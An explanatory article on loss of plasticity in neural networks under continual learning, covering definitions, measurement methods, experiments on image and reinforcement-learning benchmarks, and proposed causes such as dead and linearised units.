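# Loss of plasticity in neural networks, and why resetting units fits poorly with large Transformers

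## What does it mean for a network to lose plasticity?

A neural network learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, its weights. Loss of plasticity is a decline in this ability to learn. It develops over long training, especially when the data keep changing. A network that has lost plasticity after training on many problems in a row learns the next one more slowly, or less well, than a new network of the same design. The word "plasticity" comes from neuroscience, where it means the brain's ability to adapt its structure and form new connections.

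Most networks in use never run into the problem, because their developers train them once, freeze the weights and release them. When a lot of new data has accumulated, developers usually discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that this can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. A network that could keep learning would avoid the expense. One family of remedies tries to keep networks able to learn by resetting small parts of them to new random values during training. These remedies work well in small networks but fit poorly into the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

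### The parts of a network

A network consists of units in layers. A unit takes the numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that come out of the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant $b$ (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function $\phi$:

$$z = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b, \qquad a = \phi(z)$$

A common choice for $\phi$ is ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(0, z)$, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result $a$ goes to the next layer through the unit's outgoing weights.

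Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight grows. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla J(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $J$ for the loss on a small batch of examples, and $\alpha$ for the step size, also known as the learning rate. Backpropagation is the procedure that computes the gradient, working from the output back to the input by the chain rule. For one incoming weight of one unit it gives a product of three factors:

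$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial a}\,\phi'(z)\,x_i$$

With ReLU, the middle factor is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. So a unit whose $z$ is negative on every example always outputs zero and gets zero gradient. Its incoming weights stop changing, and the unit stays dead unless the layers below change its inputs.

A network's weights start as small random numbers. They must be random because two units with identical weights would receive identical gradients and remain identical. If the numbers are too large, signals grow from layer to layer, and if they are too small, signals fade out. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* that researchers have tuned these starting values over several decades to make networks easy to train. A new network is therefore unusually good at learning, and training moves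 it away from that condition. In the preprint *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) describe backpropagation as having two parts, random weights at the beginning and gradient descent on every example afterwards. The random part happens only once, and reset methods repeat it during training.

Many networks also rescale the values inside a layer. Layer normalisation takes the values $h_1, \dots, h_d$, computes their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and outputs

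$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{h_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta_i$$

where training sets the scales $\gamma_i$ and shifts $\beta_i$, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling every value in the layer leaves the output practically unchanged. Changing a single value alters all the outputs, because it shifts $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

A Transformer handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), with one vector of numbers for each. That vector runs through the whole stack of layers and has the name residual stream, because each block only adds something to it:

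$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow x + W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}\,\text{LN}(x))$$

LN is layer normalisation. The attention block carries information between tokens. Several attention heads work in parallel, each computing a query, a key and a value vector for every token. How well one token's query matches another's key determines how much of the second token's value flows to the first. The MLP block, on the right, treats each token separately. $W_{\text{in}}$ maps the token's vector to a wider layer of units, the non-linearity $\phi$ acts on them, and $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the result back. The GPT-style models trained in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) have four times as many units in the wide layer as dimensions in the residual stream, and their $\phi$ is GELU,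 a smooth function similar to ReLU.

### Tasks, and why this is not forgetting

Continual learning is training that goes on indefinitely while the data change. Experimenters usually change the data in steps. In *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues, 2025), the examples come from one probability distribution for a certain number of samples and then from another, and each stretch is a task. Amii (2024), the Canadian institute where several of these researchers work, gives the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs, then beavers from geese, and so on through a long series of pairs.

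Suppose such a network has been trained on 500 pairs. If it is tested on cats and dogs again without more training, it does no better than chance. This loss of earlier learning is called catastrophic forgetting. The network is then trained on pair 501, foxes and owls, with the usual number of pictures. Loss of plasticity is the ten-point gap between the 80 per cent it reaches on this new pair and the 90 per cent a fresh network reaches.

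Forgetting and loss of plasticity can each occur without the other. A network whose weights are all replaced with new random numbers has forgotten everything but learns as well as it ever did, while one whose weights are all frozen forgets nothing and cannot learn. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) observes that PackNet, which protects old tasks by freezing the units they depend on, eventually reaches this frozen state. A. Rupam Mahmood, who co-wrote the 2024 study, told Amii that networks that have lost plasticity also fail to relearn what they once knew and then forgot. Forgetting alone would not cause this, because a network that had only forgotten could relearn from the old examples.

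### Two abilities under one name

Some papers use "plasticity" to mean trainability, which is a network's ability to lower its error on the data it is training on. Others use it to mean generalisability, which is the ability to do well after training on examples it was not trained on. A network can keep one and lose the other. The best-known case is the warm-start experiment in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019).

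Ash and Adams started from a practical problem. A company that receives new data every day would like to begin today's training from yesterday's weights, which is called a warm start. They trained a network to convergence on a random half of a set of images, continued training it on the full set, and compared it with a fresh network trained on the full set from the beginning. With an 18-layer ResNet (an image network with connections that skip layers) and Adam (a form of gradient descent that adapts the step for each weight), the fresh network classified 78.0 per cent of held-out CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and the warm-started one 74.4. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the scores were 41.4 and 35.0. On SVHN, a collection of house numbers, warm starting barely reduced the ResNet's accuracy, but it reduced that of a simpler three-layer network from 76.7 to 69.4. In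 the CIFAR-10 comparison that they plotted in full, training accuracy reached its ceiling with or without the warm start.

The result is odd because both halves of the data came from the same distribution, so only the amount had changed. A few passes through the first half were enough to cause the problem. Ash and Adams also searched through batch sizes and learning rates and found warm-started networks that matched the fresh ones. But these took about as long to train as a fresh network, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so they had in effect started over. The researchers proposed a remedy called "shrink and perturb", which scales all the weights down and adds a little noise before each new round of training.

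Berariu and colleagues extended the experiment and found that final accuracy fell further as they split the data into more stages. The gap also appeared in wider and deeper networks, and in networks that moved smoothly from the partial to the full data. This last result seems to conflict slightly with *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), which found that loss of plasticity was less of an issue under gradual change. The two results may be compatible, because blending two overlapping datasets is very different from training on a long run of new tasks.

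Later training does not necessarily undo the harm. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) altered CIFAR-10 during the first 1,000 passes through the data, for instance by starting with wrong labels and gradually correcting them, then trained for 1,500 passes on the intact data. Final training accuracy hardly suffered, but test accuracy levelled off well below normal.

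Better trainability does not always help a network generalise. In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) warm-started several kinds of network, including a small Transformer for images, on a tenth of the data with half the labels replaced by random ones. They then trained each network on the full, clean set. Four existing methods for preserving trainability made the training loss fall faster, but none raised accuracy on unseen images. Even without these methods, the warm-started networks reached near-perfect training accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that modern networks tend to stay trainable after a warm start, and that loss of trainability mostly affects small networks trained for a long time. However, their experiments changed the data only once, so they do not show what happens after many changes.

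The dependence does seem to run one way. A network that can no longer make effective updates will not generalise from new data, but one that can may still fail to carry its gains over to new cases, as *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) states explicitly. Papers still define plasticity differently. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) uses "plasticity" to mean trainability, while the 2025 paper by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues uses "loss of plasticity" to mean the loss of generalisation. So a remedy that works under one definition may not work under the other.

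A network can also lose plasticity by learning more slowly. Berariu and colleagues point out that a network may still reach full performance on a new task but need much longer to get there. When training is limited, as it always is in practice, this looks the same as being unable to learn the task. It is therefore sensible to define plasticity as how much a network improves on new data under a fixed amount of training, as the 2026 study by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues does. Loss of plasticity in this sense need not be permanent, since a network can drift into a region where learning is slow and later drift out.

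### How to measure it

The most direct way to measure loss of plasticity is to record a network's accuracy on each new task and see whether it falls over the sequence. This works only if the tasks are equally hard. Dohare and colleagues drew random pairs of classes from one large image collection, so the two-thousandth pair is on average no harder than the first. Real data rarely meet this condition. French may be easier to predict than Japanese, for example, so a drop in accuracy from one to the other would not be evidence of lost plasticity. Accuracy can also rise for a while after the network's ability to learn has begun to decay, because what it learned from early tasks often speeds up learning on later ones.

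Comparison with a fresh network removes the problem of unequal difficulty, because both networks face the same task. In 2024 Klein, Luther and colleagues still found no agreed definition of plasticity loss in the literature, and in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* they proposed one that has this comparison at its core. Leaving out some generality, it is

$$\text{loss of plasticity} = c\big(O(\theta_{\text{old}})\big) - c\big(O(\theta_{\text{fresh}})\big)$$

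where $O$ is the training procedure with its budget and $c$ is the loss on the current task once training is over. A positive number means that the old network ends up worse. The trouble is that the old network has also seen related data, which the fresh one has not, so a tie may hide real damage behind a head start. The budget affects the verdict as well: a short one favours whichever network begins closer to the answer.

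Other differences can also affect the comparison. In a 2018 study by Chaudhry and colleagues, an image classifier received additional outputs with every new task and appeared to lose plasticity. When they removed the old outputs at each switch, the loss became minimal, and Dohare and colleagues infer that interference from those outputs had caused most of the apparent loss. Every comparison also takes extra computation because it requires training another network from scratch.

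A probing task avoids that. The experimenter copies the network at some point in its training, trains the copy on a task held out for the purpose, notes how well it learns, and discards it. The original carries on unaffected. Lyle and colleagues gave this procedure a formula in 2023:

$$P(\theta_t) = b - \mathbb{E}_{\ell}\big[\ell(\theta_t^*)\big]$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the weights after $t$ steps, $\theta_t^*$ are the copy's weights after training on a randomly drawn probe with loss $\ell$, and $b$ is a fixed baseline. Plasticity has declined if $P(\theta_t)$ is lower than $P(\theta_0)$, and the baseline cancels out of that comparison.

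Measured plasticity depends heavily on the choice of probe. Lyle and colleagues gave each copy of the network 2,000 steps to fit rapidly varying random targets. They had to centre the targets on the network's own average output. A fresh network's outputs are close to zero, while a trained network's often aren't, so targets centred on zero would have given the fresh network an advantage unrelated to learning. Random targets also test only memorisation, because they contain nothing to generalise from.

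A probe task that uses natural data can test both, but the network may draw on what it learned earlier. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested their language models on Vietnamese because it was unrelated to the eight training languages, which limits such transfer but doesn't rule it out. They also restarted the optimiser at each change of task. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, and outdated averages can impair learning even when the weights are fine.

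### How the findings came together

The first evidence came from psychologists who wanted to know why people recognise words they learned early in life faster than words they learned late. In *Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity*, Ellis and Lambon Ralph (2000) trained small networks by backpropagation and added some of the patterns only partway through. The late patterns stayed at a disadvantage even though training on the early ones never stopped, and the activity of the hidden units suggested that the networks gradually lost plasticity. With more training, the units drifted out of the range in which they respond roughly in proportion to their input, so $\phi'(z)$ in the gradient formula above became small.

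Smith, Cottrell and Anderson, in *The Early Word Catches the Weights*, found a similar effect in the same year with all the patterns present from the start. Their network had to reproduce 200 strings of random bits, and the later it mastered a string, the larger its final error on that string tended to be (a correlation of 0.749). This is weaker evidence of lost plasticity than it looks, because some strings are harder than others, and a network that lost no plasticity would still learn the hard ones late and poorly. Smith and colleagues noticed that the strings most similar to the rest tended to be learned first.

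The subject then received little attention until the warm-start paper. Most of the next findings came from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, so its data change whenever its behaviour does. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) took copies of game-playing agents from various points in training and trained them to imitate the outputs of random networks. In most games, copies from later in training were modestly worse at this.

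Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) described a "primacy bias" in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They let an agent that controls a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on those, and then resumed normal training. Almost a million steps later, it had not recovered. A bad agent also collects bad data, so this result alone does not prove that the agent's learning was at fault. They therefore took the data gathered by another agent, which had failed because of too many updates per step, and gave it to a fresh copy of that agent. The fresh copy improved rapidly, which showed that the data was good enough to learn from.

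Different groups gave what they saw different names. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe agents that lost the ability to learn good policies as they cycled through a series of Atari games. The names they list for this phenomenon include "implicit under-parameterization", "primacy bias" and "capacity loss". Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2025) trace the common terminology to a direct study that Richard Sutton and Shibhansh Dohare presented in 2022. Sutton and Dohare co-wrote the 2025 paper, so its account is not neutral, but papers published in the years after 2022 do use their term.

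Researchers now shared a name for the problem, but they had not established how serious it was. Dohare and colleagues found a gap in each earlier study. The psychologists' networks were shallow and did not use ReLU or Adam. Ash and Adams had studied the effect of pretraining, not a long run of changing tasks. The losses that Berariu and colleagues measured were small and came from data that did not really change. In reinforcement learning, too many other things vary at once. Nobody had yet put a standard modern network through thousands of equally hard supervised tasks to see whether it could still learn at the end.

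## What do the experiments on small networks show?

Dohare and colleagues built such a test, Continual ImageNet, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used 1,000 classes with 700 pictures each, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels to save computing time. In each task, the network had to tell two classes apart after training on 600 pictures from each, going through them 250 times. The researchers then measured its accuracy on the remaining 200 pictures and moved on to another random pair of classes, for 2,000 tasks in all. The results appear in a preprint and in a paper published in *Nature* in August 2024, with slightly different numbers in each.

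The network had three convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, followed by three fully connected layers. It learned by gradient descent with momentum, so each step kept part of the previous step's direction. At every change of task, the researchers set the weights leading into the two output units to zero. This removed the interference from old outputs that had complicated the results of the 2018 study by Chaudhry and colleagues. However, the researchers had to know when the task changed, and a learner facing a real stream of data would not know this.

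In the preprint, accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th. In the *Nature* study, accuracy reached up to 88 per cent on early tasks but by the end was near or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers and classifies an image from a weighted sum of its pixels. So after 2,000 tasks, the deep network's hidden layers no longer gave it any real advantage. It could still learn something, since guessing would score 50 per cent.

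A badly chosen step size could not explain the result. With a step size of 0.01, the network did best on the first two tasks, then declined and ended below the linear level. With 0.001 and 0.0001, it improved for a while before declining, and finished only slightly above the linear level. With 0.1, training broke down within the first few tasks. Each curve averages 30 runs, and one member of the team reproduced the experiment independently to rule out a programming error.

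Accuracy on this benchmark sometimes rose over the first ten tasks. A developer who retrains a network on new data only a few times may therefore find that earlier training helps, even where thousands of retrainings would do harm.

### Scrambled digits

Continual ImageNet takes a lot of computation, so Dohare and colleagues studied finer questions with MNIST, a set of 60,000 small grey pictures of handwritten digits. They picked a random rearrangement of the 784 pixels and applied it to every picture. The result looks like noise to a person, but a fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so the scrambled digits are exactly as hard for a fresh network to learn as the originals. Each of the roughly $10^{1930}$ possible rearrangements therefore gives a new task of equal difficulty.

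This benchmark, Online Permuted MNIST, ran for 800 tasks. In each task, the network saw 60,000 pictures once each, one at a time, with no signal that the task had changed. Its score was the share of pictures it classified correctly as they arrived, so the score also reflects how fast the network learns. In a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units, accuracy rose over the early tasks and then fell steadily for the rest of the run.

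Dohare and colleagues tried networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units per layer. The wider networks lost less plasticity, but even the widest lost some. It has roughly 208 million weights, which is a lot for classifying ten digits, so a shortage of units is very unlikely to explain its decline. These runs stopped after 150 tasks because the widest network was so slow to train, so it remains unclear whether extra width only delays the decline or also limits how far it goes.

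Changing tasks less often didn't prevent the decline either. The researchers kept the total at 48 million pictures and switched to a new rearrangement after every 10,000, 100,000 or one million pictures. Accuracy fell across tasks at all three rates, although the slowest allowed only 48 tasks.

Some popular training techniques made the loss of plasticity worse. Accuracy fell sharply when Adam, which adapts its step sizes, replaced plain gradient descent. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also worsened the problem at a rate of 10 per cent but made almost no difference at 1 per cent. A form of batch normalisation (which rescales each unit's values using statistics from recent examples) raised accuracy on early tasks but lowered it on later ones. Of the standard techniques Dohare and colleagues tried, only L2 regularisation and shrink-and-perturb, which both keep the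 weights small, beat the plain network on the last task.

Slowly-Changing Regression, a problem designed to compare activation functions, needs even less computation and takes 15 minutes on one processor core. The input is a string of 21 bits plus a constant. Fifteen of the bits stay fixed except that one of them, chosen at random, flips after every 10,000 examples. The other six take new random values for each example. A fixed network of 100 threshold units computes the correct answer, and a learner with only five hidden units has to approximate it. The learner is too small to match the whole function, so it must keep adjusting its approximation to the current inputs.

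Over the course of three million examples, the error first fell and then rose with all six activation functions tested: sigmoid, tanh, ELU, leaky ReLU, ReLU and Swish. With ReLU and tanh, it rose back to the level of a linear model. With ELU, which lets small negative values through, the error rose less, but the increase was still clear. Dohare and colleagues tried several step sizes for each function, and the error rose with every one.

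### Adding classes to a growing dataset

The *Nature* study's second image benchmark is closer to Ash and Adams's example of a company that keeps accumulating data. An 18-layer ResNet first learns five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, then five more are added at each stage until it has all of them. Pictures from earlier classes stay in the training set, so forgetting cannot explain a poor result. At 100 classes, the network's accuracy was 5 per cent below that of a network retrained from scratch. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) largely follows this design but leaves out the random distortions of the pictures and the scheduled lowering of the learning rate.

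This evidence is useful because it comes from a direct comparison with a fresh network on identical data, using an architecture that people use in practice. The cause of the gap is less clear. Ash and Adams found a gap on the same images after a single warm start, though under different training conditions, and adding new classes nineteen times did not produce an obviously larger one. The result may therefore reflect the harm that any early training on partial data does to generalisation, more than a gradual decline in the network's ability to learn.

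### Agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, Abbas and colleagues trained an agent called Rainbow on a repeating cycle of Atari video games. Rainbow is a heavily tuned version of the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. The agent played each game for 20 million frames and kept its weights when it moved to the next. A cycle of five games took 100 million frames, after which the agent returned to the first game. Some experiments lasted 50 days and two billion frames.

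Rainbow did reasonably well on its first visit to a game. In most games, it learned more slowly on each later visit and usually ended up playing worse, until eventually it stopped improving at all. Rainbow performed worse than a hypothetical "reset agent", which starts afresh on every visit and so repeats the first-visit curve each time. Abbas and colleagues added this agent to their graphs to distinguish the decline from mere forgetting.

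The researchers also measured changes inside the network during visits to the game Alien. By the tenth visit, the cycling agent's weights changed only 20 per cent as much as on the first. In an agent that had played only Alien for the same number of frames, the figure was 75 per cent. The cycling agent's loss was large, so the small changes did not mean that it had little left to learn. In its later layers, fewer than 1 per cent of the units still produced a nonzero output.

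The decline also appeared with ten games and with the older DQN. It was similar but less pronounced with visits of 10 million frames, and visits of 50 million frames did not prevent it. Each curve averages only five runs because the experiments required so much computation. Abbas and colleagues present the results as a demonstration that such agents can fail, though they may not always do so.

Results were more mixed when the tasks were more similar. Many Atari games have several modes with slightly different rules, and Abbas and colleagues cycled Rainbow through the modes of each of three games. It clearly lost plasticity in Breakout, most of all in modes that let the player catch or steer the ball. In Freeway, it recovered faster when it returned to a mode and surpassed its earlier scores. In Space Invaders, it kept performing well in all modes but one. Similarity between tasks therefore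 seems to help, but it is difficult to tell beforehand which tasks count as similar for this purpose.

Dohare and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on a simulated robotics task in which a four-legged "ant" has to learn to walk. The friction between its feet and the ground changes from time to time, so it needs a new gait. They trained the ant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which collects experience with the agent's current behaviour, makes several rounds of updates on that experience, and limits how far each round can shift the behaviour. In the preprint, the friction changed every 10 million steps to a random value between $10^{-4}$ and $10^4$, against a normal value of 1.5. Averaged over 100 runs, performance dropped at each change, partly recovered, and reached a lower peak each time. In the *Nature* version, the friction changed every two million steps, and performance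 again deteriorated.

In the *Nature* study, standard PPO declined even on the ant task where friction never changes. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the earlier findings as showing that PPO eventually collapses, and does so sooner when conditions change.

### Are the benchmarks too artificial?

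Most of these benchmarks switch abruptly between tasks, and in the image tests the tasks also have little to do with each other. Real learners don't face changes like 800 random scramblings of the same pixels. Tianhui Liu and Lili Mou raise this objection in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* Their example of natural change is the word "sick", which has gradually come to mean "cool" as well as "ill", with both senses in use at once. They accept that some changes are sudden, as when a robot moves to a new place.

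To isolate the effect of abruptness, they took existing benchmarks and blended each task into the next. In one, the network had to memorise random labels for MNIST digits, and each new task assigned new random labels to the same pictures. For the gradual version, they replaced every label with a mixture that depends on a number $\alpha$, which rises from 0 to 1 in small steps:

$$y^{(\alpha)} = \begin{cases} (1-2\alpha)\,y_{\text{old}} + 2\alpha\,u & \text{if } \alpha \le \tfrac12 \\ (2\alpha-1)\,y_{\text{new}} + (2-2\alpha)\,u & \text{if } \alpha > \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

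Here $u$ gives every digit the same probability. The target changes gradually from the old label to $u$, and then from $u$ to the new label. Where such blending made no sense, the researchers instead replaced a growing share of the old task's examples with examples from the new task.

When tasks switched abruptly, the training accuracy of a four-layer network fell from 100 per cent to chance within 50 tasks, despite layer normalisation. An 18-layer ResNet also lost the ability to learn random labels for larger images, despite skip connections and batch normalisation. When tasks changed gradually, the networks largely kept their ability to learn, and finer steps helped more. In one comparison, abrupt switches caused a sharp drop in accuracy after about 20 tasks, a single halfway stage (steps of 0.5) helped somewhat, and steps of 0.02 kept accuracy nearly perfect. A text task with a single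 Transformer block showed the same ordering.

The severity of the loss also depended on what changed. When Liu and Mou scrambled the pixels in EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, instead of reassigning labels, accuracy on unseen images fell by only about 10 per cent over 100 tasks with abrupt changes between them. Random labels are an especially harsh test because they have no pattern to discover, so the network must memorise each one and then overwrite it. A large benefit from gradual change on random labels may therefore not carry over to data with real structure.

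Blending labels is also an odd kind of gradual change, because halfway through each transition the training data push the network to give the same noncommittal answer for every picture. The network can therefore unlearn the old labels before the new ones appear. Changes in the real world rarely include such an interval. The word "sick", for example, took on a new meaning without going through a period when it had no definite meaning. The version that mixes old and new examples has no such interval, and it also preserved plasticity.

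Liu and Mou support their results with a theorem. Suppose training has brought the weights to the bottom of a smooth, bowl-shaped region of the loss. A small change in the task turns the loss $f(\theta)$ into $g(\theta) = f(W\theta)$, where the matrix $W$ is close to the identity. The lowest point then moves from $\theta^*$ to $W^{-1}\theta^*$. If it moves only a little, the old weights still lie inside the new bowl, and gradient descent can move them to the new minimum. The same reasoning applies after each change, so the network can adapt to a long series of small changes.

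This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Because $g$ is $f$ with its inputs transformed, the new minimum has the same loss as the old one. The theorem therefore assumes that an equally good solution exists nearby, and shows that the network can reach it. In a real sequence of tasks, the nearby solution might be slightly worse each time, and the network could follow it into a bad region. Each step can also shrink the area in which the guarantee holds, by a factor of $1-\varepsilon$ for a change of size $\varepsilon$.

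Two of the earlier experiments suggest that loss of plasticity may not require abrupt change. In Slowly-Changing Regression, only one of 15 bits flips at a time, with 10,000 examples between flips, and the networks still declined. This doesn't refute Liu and Mou, because each flip is still a small jump and a learner with five units is an extreme case, but it shows that modest, well-spaced changes can be enough. The ant with constant friction is stronger evidence, since nobody changed its environment at all.

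Its data still drifted as its behaviour changed, though, without any task boundaries. PPO's failure here is evidence that gradual change can be harmful. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, also trained PPO agents on single, unchanging environments and saw performance collapse in three of six Atari games and three of four simulated walking tasks. More rounds of updates on each batch of experience made performance collapse sooner. Fewer rounds delayed the collapse but did not prevent it if training went on long enough.

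A collapse in reinforcement learning may have causes that an image classifier doesn't share. The agents that Grieco and colleagues studied choose each action $a$ from a normal distribution whose mean $\mu(s)$ comes from the network and whose spread is $\sigma$. The gradient of an action's log-probability with respect to the network's weights $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, J(s)^\top \xi, \qquad \xi = \frac{a - \mu(s)}{\sigma}$$

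where $J(s)$ describes how the mean responds to the weights. As the agent explores less, $\sigma$ shrinks and the gradients grow. The curvature of the loss grows faster still, in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$, so steps that used to be safe begin to overshoot. Grieco and colleagues argue that this accounts for much of the loss of plasticity on the ant benchmark, and that known remedies work there partly through their indirect effect on $\sigma$. If so, the constant-friction ant tells us less about neural networks in general than it first appears to.

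That explanation can't cover the Atari games, where the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions and there is no $\sigma$ to shrink. In the Phoenix collapse that Moalla and colleagues examined in detail, the agent became more random, choosing almost evenly among all its actions whatever was on the screen. They also gave copies of the agent the imitation test that Lyle and colleagues had used. Copies from later in training did worse, and the error rose sharply around the time of the collapse. The agent had lost some of its ability to learn, as well as its skill at the game.

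Together, these results suggest that abrupt changes speed up the decline, and that slow drift can sometimes be enough to cause it. Liu and Mou's data are consistent with this, since the gradual version of their MNIST test still showed a minor loss after task 35. Their permutation test also ran for only 100 tasks, compared with 800 for Dohare and colleagues, so it could have missed a slower decline. Their objection still affects how to interpret the headline results. A fall to the level of a linear network after 2,000 unrelated tasks shows that standard training can fail badly, but it is a poor estimate of how much plasticity a network would lose on data that change the way language does.

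## Why does long training make later learning harder?

An abrupt change of task can damage a network within the first few updates. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* describes a small network that had memorised random labels for MNIST digits and was then given new random labels. The network was confident in its old answers, most of which were now wrong, so the loss and the gradients became very large. The first updates mostly erased the old answers, and only later ones fitted the new labels. During this erasing, an update tended to push a unit's sum $z$ in the same direction for every picture, and the number of dead units rose sharply. Some units recovered later, once the gradients from different pictures became more varied.

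The same team then trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, replacing between 1 and 100 per cent of the labels at a time. They made smaller changes more often so that every network had the same total amount of relabelling. Replacing 1 per cent at a time did little harm, but replacing 10 per cent already caused a rapid decline. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* similarly found that blending one task into the next largely preserves plasticity.

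Adam can make the shock worse. It keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v$, of the squared gradient, and moves the weight in proportion to $m/\sqrt{v}$. With the usual settings, $m$ keeps 90 per cent of its old value at each step and $v$ keeps 99.9 per cent. Suppose a steady gradient suddenly becomes 100 times larger. Ten steps later, $m$ has grown about 65-fold but $\sqrt{v}$ only tenfold, so Adam's steps are about 6.5 times their normal size. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues showed that default Adam diverged on repeatedly relabelled MNIST digits and left most of the network's ReLU units dead. Letting $v$ adapt faster and adding a larger constant to the denominator prevented this. But networks also lose plasticity when the optimiser is stable, and researchers have proposed several kinds of lasting damage to explain why.

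### Dead and dormant units

A ReLU unit is dead when its sum $z$ is negative for every input. Take a unit with two inputs between 0 and 1, weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and a bias of −6. The largest sum it can reach is $0.8 + 0.5 - 6 = -4.7$, so it always outputs zero. Suppose the loss would fall steeply if the unit became active, with $\partial J/\partial a = -50$. For an example in which both inputs are 1, the gradient for the first weight is

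$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_1} = -50 \times \phi'(-4.7) \times 1 = -50 \times 0 \times 1 = 0$$

With a bias of −1, the sum would be 0.3 and the gradient would be −50. The dead unit's gradient is zero, however large the error. Weight decay doesn't revive it either. Halving the weights and the bias gives a maximum sum of −2.35, and shrinking everything by the same factor never changes the sign. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that gradient descent cannot change a unit's incoming weights, whatever the task, as long as the unit stays saturated on all the data it receives.

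Few units are completely silent, so researchers often count dormant units instead. The usual score divides a unit's average activity by the average for its layer:

$$s_j = \frac{\text{mean over inputs of } |a_j|}{\text{mean over inputs and units in the layer of } |a|}$$

A unit with a score of 0.02 is 2 per cent as active as the average unit in its layer. The experimenter chooses a threshold and calls every unit below it dormant.

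Dead units accumulate in many networks that lose plasticity, including the Atari agent of Abbas and colleagues. In *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Farias and Jozefiak (2025) saw the number of inactive units rise on Permuted MNIST as accuracy fell. But networks also lose plasticity when their units cannot die. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 1,280 MNIST digits whose labels they repeatedly shuffled. A network with leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, lost plasticity just as one with ReLU did.

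Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, tested whether the share of active units predicts plasticity. They saved copies of a network throughout training and measured how far each copy could reduce its loss on a new task, as a fraction of the initial loss. They then compared pairs of copies to see whether the one with more active units also learned better. On Slowly-Changing Regression, the share of active units ranked about 67 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On Permuted MNIST, it ranked only 35 to 39 per cent correctly, so the copy with more active units was usually the worse learner.

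A dead unit can sometimes recover without a reset. If layer normalisation acts on the sums $z$ just before the ReLU, changing a dead unit's sum also changes the outputs of the live units. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) show in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* that a small gradient therefore reaches the dead unit's weights. Adam can still make a useful update from this gradient because the size of its steps does not depend on the gradient's overall size. A standard Transformer normalises before $W_{\text{in}}$, not between $W_{\text{in}}$ and $\phi$, so dead units in its MLP blocks do not receive this gradient.

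### Units that have become linear

A ReLU unit whose sum is positive for every input passes the sum on unchanged, so gradients still flow through it, but it no longer contributes any non-linearity. If all the units in a layer become linear, the layer could merge with the next one, because $W_2(W_1x) = (W_2W_1)x$. A unit with a smooth activation function becomes nearly linear when its sum barely varies from one input to another. The DeepMind team call units that have become linear "zombie units", and they saw the number of them jump immediately after a task change in convolutional networks with several different activation functions. Such units may help explain why networks with leaky ReLU decline.

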